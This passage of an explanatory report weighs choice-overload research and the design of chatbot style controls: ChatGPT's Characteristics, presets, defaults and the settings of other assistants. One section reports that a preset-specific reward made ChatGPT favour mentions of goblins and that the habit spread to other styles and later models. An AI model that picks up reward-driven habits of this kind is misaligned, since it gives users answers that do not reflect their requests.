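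The method used by Wojtowicz and colleagues did worst on answers from language models, the domain closest to a general chatbot. It produced 15 dimensions for these answers, including conciseness, efficiency, depth, clarity and structure. On average, the other 14 accounted for 46% of the variation in each dimension, compared with 10% for wines. Together, the 15 captured only 6% of the variation between answers, versus 15% to 17% in the other three domains. Some dimensions also lack a real trade-off. For example, one end of the structure dimension is "chaotic", which few people want.

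A likely reason is that "answers from language models" covers code, letters and everything else, so it isn't really one domain. Separate dimensions for code and for personal messages might do better, but the researchers didn't test that or whether dimensions transfer between domains. They also predicted choices between existing options, so it's still unknown whether changing "You value conciseness" to "You prioritize conciseness" would shorten a generated letter by the right amount without changing its warmth.

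## What choice overload research found

Even a control that works as labeled takes effort to read and set, so a long panel of them could leave users worse off. Psychologists call it *choice overload* when people become less satisfied, less confident or less willing to choose as the number of options grows. Most of their evidence concerns people picking one item, such as a chocolate or a pen, from a small or large selection.

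### The jam, chocolate and essay studies

In 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published an experiment with a tasting table in an upscale grocery store. The table held either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and everyone who stopped received a coupon for $1 off a jam of that brand. According to *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010), the larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of those who saw it used the coupon to buy a jam, compared with 30% of those who saw the smaller one.

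The larger display may have attracted people who were curious about the table but didn't want to buy jam. That could explain the whole gap only if the larger display attracted about ten times as many shoppers as the smaller one.

In a second study, people chose from 6 or 30 exotic chocolates. Those who had 30 enjoyed the choice more but also found it more difficult and frustrating. They were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked (5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3), and 12% of them took a box of chocolates as payment instead of money, compared with 48% of those who had 6. Iyengar and Lepper also found that people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from.

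### Replications and the first meta-analysis

Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket with 504 shoppers, about twice as many as in the original, and found no overload. Greifeneder found none with chocolates, and a version with jelly beans found none either. The replications' procedures differed slightly from the originals, and German shoppers might differ from American ones. But if such small changes can remove the effect, a designer can't assume it will appear in a product as different as a chatbot.

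Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. For each condition, they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation within groups. A positive d means overload, and a negative d means people did better with more options. The original jam study has a d of 0.77 and the German one 0.02.

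Their model allows the true effect to differ between experiments:

d_i = D + u_i + e_i

Here D is the mean effect, u_i is how far the true effect in experiment i lies from that mean, and e_i is sampling error. The estimate of D was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. The variance of u was 0.12, a standard deviation of about 0.35. If true effects follow a normal distribution, about 30% of them are above 0.2, which researchers conventionally call a small effect, and about 26% are below −0.2. The average can therefore be near zero even if extra options cause overload in many situations and help in nearly as many others.

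Removing the six highest and six lowest results left the mean at zero and eliminated most of the variation beyond sampling error. Scheibehenne and colleagues infer that a few extreme studies produced most of the differences. But trimming both ends of any set of results makes it look more uniform, so this doesn't show that the extreme results were flukes.

Some differences between experiments did predict the effect. People with expertise or clear preferences benefited from larger sets, and their d was 0.50 lower. Effects were 0.27 higher in journal articles than in unpublished work, a sign of publication bias. The size of the large set had no detectable relation to the effect, so these data can't be used to set a number at which choice becomes excessive.

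### The dispute over the average

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2010) objected in *Commentary on Scheibehenne, Greifeneder, and Todd Choice Overload* that a single average is uninformative when overload has several causes. They wanted researchers to ask when overload occurs instead of whether it does, and called for a meta-analysis based on a theory of those causes.

An earlier experiment by Chernev illustrates the objection. People chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. The effect was −0.36 for those who already had an ideal chocolate in mind and 0.72 for the others. The average is 0.18, which describes neither group.

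Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011), in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*, replied that they had originally left out conditions with prior preferences or time pressure. The journal's reviewers, one of whom co-wrote the commentary, had asked them to put these back. Without those conditions, the mean effect was 0.04 across 56 conditions. When they also excluded their own experiments, the mean rose to 0.14 across 37 conditions, with a confidence interval that still included zero. This last result doesn't rule out a small overload effect, but it is far below the effect in the jam study.

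Scheibehenne and colleagues also argued that although clear preferences make large sets beneficial, this doesn't mean that people without them suffer from overload. In 58 of the 63 conditions, participants had no strong preferences or expertise, and overload still didn't appear reliably. The researchers also warned that the hypothesis becomes impossible to test if supporters explain every null result by adding another precondition for overload.

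The average effect is a reasonable first guess for a designer who knows nothing about the users or the task, but one who knows that users are hurried and unsure what they want should expect a different effect.

### Four conditions that make overload more likely

In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) carried out the kind of analysis they had called for, with 99 observations and 7,202 participants. They found that four factors each significantly influenced overload. The jam examples below are illustrations.

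| Factor | Overload less likely | Overload more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the set | One jam is clearly the best | Each jam is better in a different way |
| Difficulty of the task | The shopper has all afternoon | The store closes in two minutes |
| Uncertainty about preferences | The shopper always likes apricot | The shopper has never tried any of the flavors |
| Goal of the decision | The shopper is only looking around | The shopper must pick one and wants to spend little effort |

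These influences can be large in individual experiments. In one that Scheibehenne and colleagues included, the effect was 0.08 when people had enough time and 1.21 when they felt rushed, though each condition had only 21 participants. In another, the effect was 0.22 when people picked a kind of jelly bean before deciding whether to buy, and −0.67 when they decided whether to buy first. Someone who has already decided to buy may see a large selection as an advantage, while someone looking for the best item has more options to rule out.

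Once they accounted for these factors, Chernev and colleagues found a significant overall effect. What "overall" means in such a model depends on how the researchers code the factors. Take the chocolate experiment and write the effect as

d = a + bx

where x is 1 for people with an ideal chocolate in mind and 0 for everyone else. Then a is 0.72 and b is −1.08. With the opposite coding, a is −0.36. The same data can therefore yield a positive or a negative baseline effect, and only the difference between the groups stays the same size. For a designer, the four factors are more useful than the overall figure.

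The choice of studies may also have raised the 2015 result. According to Research Live's *New frontiers*, the 2015 analysis drew on 53 experiments from 21 published articles. The 2010 analysis included 16 unpublished manuscripts, and unpublished work tended to report less overload.

### Later analyses and replications

Further replications failed to find a general effect. Scheibehenne's team tested 598 people choosing restaurants, charities or music, and overload appeared only when people had to justify their choice (Jarrett, 2009, *Is less always more?*). In their 2011 reply, Scheibehenne and colleagues list three more studies, including one on Medicare drug plans, by other researchers who apparently expected overload and had trouble finding it.

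In *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, Zhang and Xu (2021) think the results conflict because satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a turning point and then falls, and the turning point differs between people and situations.

A simple example shows how this could produce an average of zero. Suppose a person's satisfaction falls with the square of the distance between the number of options, X, and that person's ideal number, X*. Going from 6 options to 24 then changes satisfaction by

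(6 − X*)² − (24 − X*)² = 36(X* − 15)

The change is −180 for a newcomer whose ideal is 10 options and +180 for an experienced buyer whose ideal is 20. An experiment with equal numbers of both would show no average effect, although each person has a point beyond which more options do harm.

To test for such a curve, Zhang and Xu sorted existing experiments by the midpoint of their small and large sets, then measured how much the results varied among experiments with similar midpoints. The variation peaked in the middle of the range, which can't happen if satisfaction only rises or only falls. If conditions such as time pressure merely made the curve steeper, the results should vary least near the turning point, so a peak in the middle requires the turning point itself to move.

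This evidence is indirect, because most of the experiments compared only two set sizes and weren't designed to trace a curve. Experiments with medium-sized sets may also have varied more for other reasons. Scheibehenne and colleagues had earlier fitted one curve to all the experiments, and it explained only 2% of the variation. The two findings are compatible, because a single curve would fit badly if the turning point moves. Together they suggest that a limit that suits newcomers may be too low for experienced users.

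### Options, attributes and settings

A decision can be made larger by adding options, attributes or settings. An *option* is one of the things a person chooses from, such as a jam. An *attribute* is a quality that every option has, such as price or sweetness. A *setting* is a quality that a person can change or leave alone, such as the amount of sugar in a coffee. Iyengar and Lepper varied the number of options, as do most studies of choice overload.

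*Less may be more when choosing is difficult* (Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber, 2010) varied both the number of options and the number of attributes. In the first experiment, 121 students chose from 6, 15 or 30 pens, which differed only in color for some students and also in design, width, ink color, how long they lasted and how well the ink resisted light for others. In the second, participants chose from 6 or 30 MP3 players with 4 or 9 attributes and had a chance to win the one they picked.

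The table shows the effect of offering 30 options instead of 6, as calculated for the 2010 meta-analysis. Positive numbers mean overload.

| Product | Attributes | Effect of more options (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Pens | 1 | −0.12 |
| Pens | 6 | 0.81 |
| MP3 players | 4 | −0.28 |
| MP3 players | 9 | 0.54 |

The larger selection lowered satisfaction only when the options had many attributes. One reason may be the amount of information, since 30 pens with six attributes each come with 180 facts, while six such pens come with 36. The evidence is modest because the interaction between the number of options and the number of attributes in the pen experiment fell just short of statistical significance.

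Greifeneder and colleagues found that extra attributes made choosing a pen feel more complex (the rating rose from 3.78 to 4.86 out of 9) but by themselves had no significant effect on satisfaction. Describing one answer on six qualities therefore doesn't necessarily create overload, though showing 30 candidate answers with six scores each is much closer to the condition in which the study found overload.

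Studies of *mass customization*, in which buyers assemble a product from modules, come closest to the problem of choosing a model's settings. Dellaert and Stremersch (2004), in *Consumer preferences for mass customization*, use the example of a computer whose buyer picks the processor, memory size and monitor. They varied four features of the process: how much buyers could customize, how many options each module had, how the seller showed prices, and whether buyers started from a default version.

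Within the fairly wide range tested, adding modules and choices didn't significantly increase how complex the task seemed, and buyers got computers that suited them better. An increase too small to detect could still matter to some people, and someone buying a computer has more reason to make an effort than someone asking a chatbot for a short letter. Even so, this result is more relevant to sliders than the jam study is.

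Defaults mattered too. Dellaert and Stremersch found that a basic starting version worked better than an advanced one, because people who started from the advanced version might buy more than they needed. In the 2005 published version, *Marketing Mass Customized Products*, they also report that experts found customization less complex than novices did, and that complexity reduced the product's value less for experts.

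Extra settings can be attractive in themselves. Dellaert and Dabholkar (2009), in *Increasing the Attractiveness of Mass Customization*, found that people's intention to customize a product online depended strongly on the control and enjoyment they expected, as well as on complexity and the product itself. They measured only intentions, so we can't infer how many people would keep using the settings.

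Counting combinations exaggerates how hard settings are to use. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Paradox of Choice* notes that Starbucks has boasted of "87,000 drink combinations", but no customer reads a menu of 87,000 drinks. The nine SteerLM attributes, with five levels each, allow 1,953,125 combinations, but a user who wants only a shorter answer has to find one of the nine attributes and change its level.

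### From jams to sliders

The jam study supports giving a model few sliders only if users resemble shoppers who suffer from overload, adding a slider is like adding another jam, and leaving a slider unadjusted is a loss.

Users may well resemble those shoppers. Someone who opens a settings panel for the first time has to read each label, which takes effort. They may not know whether they want warmth at 2 or 3, just as a shopper may not know whether they like an exotic jam. They probably want to finish quickly and return to their question. Chernev and colleagues' results suggest each of these conditions makes overload more likely.

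Adding a slider may not affect users the way adding another jam does. Choosing one jam usually means giving up the others, whereas a user can ask for both warmth and brevity. But the user still faces a trade-off when changing one quality affects another. If extra warmth makes the bereavement message longer, the user has to compare a warm, long draft with a cooler, short one. This is harder than comparing jams on a table because the user can't see either draft before choosing the settings.

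The numbers of options tested don't transfer well either. Most of the experiments compared about 6 options with 24 to 30. Even if each slider counted as an option, they would provide little evidence about the effect of going from four sliders to nine.

The biggest difference between choosing a jam and setting sliders is that sliders have defaults. A shopper who doesn't choose goes home without a jam, but a user who ignores every slider still gets an answer. If only 3% of users changed a setting, the other 97% might be overwhelmed or happy with the default. Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that "no choice" can mean putting off a decision, preferring the status quo, or judging that choosing isn't worth the effort. The share of people who use a slider is therefore a poor measure of overload. A bad default would still hurt users who never open the panel, however few sliders it contains.

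A user can also reverse a setting after reading one answer, so they can find out what they like by trying it, while a shopper has to predict more about what they'll like, even after tasting a few jams. Each setting the user tries produces another answer to read, but a wrong guess about warmth matters less than buying a jar of jam nobody wants to eat.

*Decision Focus and Consumer Choice among Assortments* (Chernev, 2006) describes a conflict in earlier findings: people opt for larger selections but are often less confident about what they choose from them. Users might likewise ask for twenty sliders and then feel unsure about their settings, so asking them whether they want more sliders won't settle how many to offer.

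Repeated use weakens the comparison further. The jam study measured one visit to one table, while someone may use the same assistant for years. If setting ten sliders takes five minutes and the settings apply to the next 500 answers, that is 0.6 seconds per answer. Growing familiarity with the sliders should also let users handle more of them, if Zhang and Xu are right about the turning point. Both benefits depend on settings carrying over between tasks. If users had to set ten new sliders for every letter or Python function, they would spend five minutes each time, and many of the labels would be unfamiliar.

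## How many preference controls to show users

ChatGPT has four style settings, which OpenAI calls Characteristics: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Users set each one to More, Default or Less. OpenAI launched the settings in December 2025, and ten months later the technology columnist Komando (2026) described the same four in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*.

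Four controls with three levels each allow 81 combinations (3⁴). Users also pick one of seven base styles, such as Professional, Quirky or Default, which brings the total to 567.

None of the controls is for correctness or length. A user who wants shorter answers can write an instruction or pick the Efficient base style, which also makes the tone plainer.

### What the four controls change

OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes less warmth as a more emotionally neutral tone with no change in length or completeness. It does not specify this for more warmth, so a warmer answer could be longer or leave something out.

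OpenAI's warmer and cooler sample answers to a request for job-interview tips both have 26 words, but only the cooler one mentions researching the company and confirming the logistics. The samples are illustrations, so they don't show how often ChatGPT's warmer answers leave out advice.

The samples for less warmth and less enthusiasm are nearly interchangeable, with the same neutral tone and the same five pieces of advice. So the two controls may overlap when users turn them down, but they differ when users turn them up. For example, a person whose father has just died may want a kind reply but not an excited one.

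OpenAI hasn't said that the controls correspond to dimensions of a reward model. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, they probably work as an extension of custom instructions, the written preferences users can save in the same settings window. If so, "less warmth" is an instruction the model follows when it answers, not a change to a reward weight.

Adding levels beyond three helps only if users can tell neighboring levels apart. This also applies to sliders, which the reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* would have preferred. Suppose the warmth of answers at each setting has a standard deviation of 1, and average warmth differs by 2 between the lowest and highest settings. If the averages at two settings differ by Δ, the higher setting gives the warmer answer with probability Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

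| Levels over the same range | Distance between neighbors | Higher setting gives the warmer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 11 | 0.2 | 56% |

With 11 levels, moving the slider one step would be only slightly better than a coin toss at making the next answer warmer.

### A preset with its own reward

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a separate reward signal that encouraged playfulness when the model's instructions included Nerdy, a style preset. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this signal also favored answers mentioning goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the other styles.

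The habit spread to other styles. As mentions of the creatures increased in training with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit, especially where it reused the model's own answers as examples. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never offered the preset, but it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

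A control trained with its own reward can therefore affect people who never use it, even after the company removes it. A developer who adds such a control needs to test the model with it off as well as on.

### Where a permanent setting applies

Characteristics carry over from chat to chat, and a change of base style applies even to existing conversations. But OpenAI says that code, email drafts and résumés follow the user's instructions and the context instead of the base style. Friendly would therefore change how ChatGPT speaks to the bereaved user but not the draft to the manager. For the Python function, it could change the introduction but not the code. OpenAI doesn't mention this rule for the four Characteristics.

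The rule prevents some unwanted effects, but a single conversational style can still suit some topics badly. OpenAI recommends its Efficient style for technical tasks. In one of its sample conversations, a user whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks whether they are overthinking it, and the Efficient reply begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." A programmer who chose Efficient for Python questions might get a similar reply when writing about a death in the family.

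Saved memories and custom instructions can also weaken or override a base style. Komando recommends deleting instructions such as "be encouraging" before choosing a blunter style. Otherwise, the style shown in the settings panel is only partly in effect.

### What other assistants offer

Other leading assistants rely more on written instructions:

| Assistant | How users set the style | Where the setting applies |
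|---|---|---|
| Claude | written instructions; saved styles that users call with a command | all chats, one project or one conversation |
| Gemini | written instructions, along with past chats and connected apps | each new chat, unless the user turns personalization off |
| Microsoft Copilot Chat | written instructions and memory | later conversations |

Anthropic has moved away from presets. In *Styles are moving to skills* (mid-2026), it announced that it would remove Claude's Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles, along with the styles menu. Custom styles become skills, which users turn on and then call by typing a command. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* also describes instructions that apply only within a project, so a user could ask for terse answers in a coding project without affecting personal letters.

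Google says Gemini users can regenerate an answer without personalization to see what difference personalization made. But settings don't always carry over between one company's products. Instructions for Gmail and Docs don't sync with those in the Gemini app, according to Google's *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions*.

Microsoft briefly offered something closer to Characteristics. Copilot's Real Talk mode had two controls, one for response depth (standard or compressed) and one for writing style (standard or casual), according to Windows Report's *Copilot Real Talk Goes Global as Microsoft Pushes More Human-Like AI*. Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot's Real Talk* (2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew the mode within about two months and said it had always been an experiment. That July, the University of Iowa (2026) was telling its Copilot Chat users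 to write custom instructions and review the assistant's memory.

These changes show that a company can withdraw a control that some users rely on. They don't show that presets or separate controls fail, because the companies haven't published how many people used them or whether those people got better answers.

### Experiments on recommendations and controls

Researchers have tested list length and user control in recommender systems, which suggest films or songs. *Understanding Choice Overload in Recommender Systems* (Bollen, Knijnenburg and colleagues, 2010) compared three lists of films: 5 good matches, 20 good matches, and 20 that began with good matches and got worse. People found the list of 20 good matches more attractive than the list of 5, but they spent longer searching it, found it harder to choose, and were no more satisfied with the film they picked.

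This experiment varied the number of results, not settings, so it is more relevant to an assistant that offers several drafts. A bereaved user might like being offered 20 good letters to their manager but find comparing them exhausting.

Jin, Tintarev and Verbert (2018) varied which controls users had in *Effects of Personal Characteristics on Music Recommender Systems with Different Levels of Controllability*. The three controls let users change the recommended songs, their listening profile, and the algorithm's weights. Each control was either present or absent, which made eight versions of the system, with about 30 of the 240 participants per version.

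The best single control was over the recommended songs, which is like editing a draft instead of changing the model's settings. The best combination was control over the profile and the weights, which did better than all three controls together. But with 30 people per version, the ranking of similar versions is uncertain.

People with more musical expertise thought the recommendations were better and accepted more of them. This fits the finding from choice overload research that people who know what they want cope better with many options. Beginners and experts could therefore need different panels. Visual memory, which might have helped people cope with a busier screen, had no detectable effect on mental effort, so a memory test wouldn't help a designer decide which panel to give someone.

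Experiments with language models are scarcer and haven't settled how many controls to show. The user tests in *From Words to Widgets* and *From Weights to Words*, for example, didn't compare a short panel of controls with a long one.

### Defaults affect more people than controls do

People often leave software settings at their defaults. In *Do Users Change Their Settings?*, Jared Spool (2011) recalled asking people to send him their Microsoft Word settings file. Several hundred did, and fewer than 5% of them had changed any of the more than 150 settings. This was an informal survey of volunteers using an old version of Word, so the figure may not hold for chatbots.

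Users may leave a setting unchanged even if they don't like it. Automatic saving was off by default, and users told Spool's team that Microsoft must have had a reason. According to Spool, it was off because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros.

The evidence for ChatGPT is weaker. Komando writes that almost nobody she knows has touched the style settings, but that is an anecdote. OpenAI's 2.5% figure covers only the Nerdy preset, and it is a share of responses, so a few very active users could account for much of it.

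If 5% of users adjust a control, improving the default by one point for the other 95% does as much good in total as a control that gives each of its users 19 points. This comparison treats every user's gain as equally important. A control may still be worth having for a small group with a strong need, such as people who can't follow long or complicated answers.

In May 2026, OpenAI also gave all users a new default model with fewer gratuitous emoji and less unnecessary formatting in casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*. Users could already ask for both changes through Characteristics, but the new default also reached people who had never opened the settings.

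### What happened when OpenAI removed its model menu

OpenAI's experience with model selection in ChatGPT shows how much a default can change behavior and how strongly some users object to losing an option. Before August 2025, paying ChatGPT users picked from a menu of models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu and introduced a router, which sends each prompt to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons before answering.

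After GPT-5 launched, many users complained that they missed GPT-4o's friendlier tone. OpenAI then restored the older model for paying users, according to TechRadar's *This underrated ChatGPT feature lets you replace AI's annoying personality*. Within a week of the launch, OpenAI also let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking. Wired's *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (2025) reports that in December the company stopped automatic routing for people on the free and cheapest plans, who could still select reasoning themselves.

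Access to older models has since been temporary. When the default model changed in May 2026, paying users could keep using the previous one for three months. In November, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on December 23 and would generally retire models two generations old, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026).

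The router did change which models people used. On August 10, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the share of people using a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Evidently few people had been choosing a reasoning model from the menu. The router may not explain the whole increase, though, because GPT-5's launch also changed the models and their usage limits.

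The protests are harder to interpret because OpenAI removed the old models and changed the default at the same time. Users may have objected to losing a choice, to losing GPT-4o in particular, or to GPT-5's tone. People who complain online also aren't a random sample of users. The episode shows that an option can matter a great deal to some users, but a company can't infer from it how many style controls to offer. A warmth control should change only warmth, while choosing GPT-4o changed tone, knowledge and reasoning together.

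Engadget suggests the Characteristics probably grew out of this episode. A warmth setting might satisfy someone who found GPT-5 cold, but not someone who wanted GPT-4o's whole manner back.

These complaints have returned over the merging of ChatGPT's separate Chat and Work modes, which OpenAI planned for December 2026. An early user quoted in TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone* complained that the merged version had turned into a standard assistant. Users can lose a style they have spent time setting up even if every control remains available.

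### Splitting a quality can give it more weight

Dividing one control into several can also change what people ask for. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weigh three objectives against one another. They described some objectives with a single attribute and split others into several. People gave the same objective more total weight when it was split.

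One possible explanation is that people start by dividing the weight equally among everything on the list and then don't adjust far enough. A simple model of this is

share = (1 − a)w + a(m/K)

where w is the weight the person really wants a quality to have, m is the number of sliders for that quality, K is the total number of sliders, and a is the pull towards equal division, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a user cares equally about warmth and brevity, so w is 0.5 for each. With one slider for each, warmth gets half the weight. If the designer splits the warmth slider into sympathy, tact and friendliness, three of the four sliders concern warmth. With a = 0.5, warmth's share rises to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 62.5%. The bereavement message would become warmer and longer, although the user's wishes hadn't changed.

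A group of narrow sliders can take too much of the total weight even if each one has little effect. This differs from the dilution calculated for a panel of 20 weights.

The experiment concerned weights, so it doesn't apply directly to controls that set a target, such as ChatGPT's, but users could make a similar mistake with those. Komando's setup turns down all four Characteristics, and lowering three of them (warmth, enthusiasm and emoji) can make an answer sound less cheerful. Someone who follows it to get slightly less cheerfulness might get much less.

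A designer can reduce the bias by asking for the broad choice first. Users decide how much warmth should count compared with brevity, and only those who want more detail divide the warmth share among sympathy, tact and friendliness. Splitting warmth into smaller sliders then can't increase its total weight.

### Four interfaces for the same two requests

The table compares four interfaces for the Python function and the bereavement message. No experiment has compared all four, so the ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and the tests of steering precision.

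| Interface | Effort | Predictability | Persistence across tasks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few permanent controls | a minute or so, once | fairly good for narrow labels such as emoji | high, even where the setting doesn't fit | moderate for style, poor for content |
| Presets | one choice | poor at first, because each changes several qualities | high, even where the preset doesn't fit | low |
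| Controls that appear by task | some effort for each task | depends on the system recognizing the task | low, unless the system saves settings by task | good for the qualities it shows |
| Plain-language instructions | some typing each time, or once if saved | varies with the wording and the model | the user can choose | good for content, weaker for degree |

Permanent controls work best for preferences that hold in almost every context. A user who dislikes emoji probably dislikes them both in an explanation of code and in a reply about a death. Warmth is less suited to a permanent control, because the same user may want none when asking about a Python function and a lot after their father dies.

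A setting that fits the user soon saves more time than it takes to set up. Komando's setup takes 60 seconds, so if typing "no emoji, fewer lists" takes 10 seconds, the setup saves time from the seventh request onwards. Anthropic suggests using a preset in Claude Code, its programming assistant, when people keep asking for the same voice or format. Repeated requests are also a good sign of which preferences should have a permanent control.

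Presets take even less effort to use, but their effects are harder to predict. OpenAI describes Candid as direct and encouraging, so a user who picks it for honest criticism of their code gets encouragement too. Adding separate controls complicates this, because a user can choose Friendly and set warmth to Less, and the labels don't show which setting takes priority.

Controls that change with the task can have more specific labels. The Python request might show "explain the change" and "add comments", while the bereavement request might show "formality" and "length of the draft". Each panel needs only a few controls, although the system could have dozens in total. But users have to read new labels when the task changes, and the system may misclassify the task. If it treats the bereavement request as routine office email, it might not offer a control for sympathy. Saving the settings for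 each kind of task would reduce the effort, provided users can see which settings are active.

Plain language is the only one of the four that lets users state a requirement the designer didn't foresee. "Keep the items in their original order" and "don't say how he died" are easy to type, and anyone can check whether the answer complies. Degrees are harder to specify, because "a little warmer" has no fixed size. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, telling models to leave other qualities alone didn't prevent side effects. Users also have to know what to ask for. Someone who doesn't realize that the quick fix for the Python function can reorder the list won't think to forbid it.

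An assistant can combine these interfaces without showing a long panel. For example, if a user types "make it warmer but keep it short", the assistant can revise the draft and offer to remember the preference for personal messages only. If the user accepts, the preference appears as a setting they can change or delete, and it doesn't affect answers about Python.
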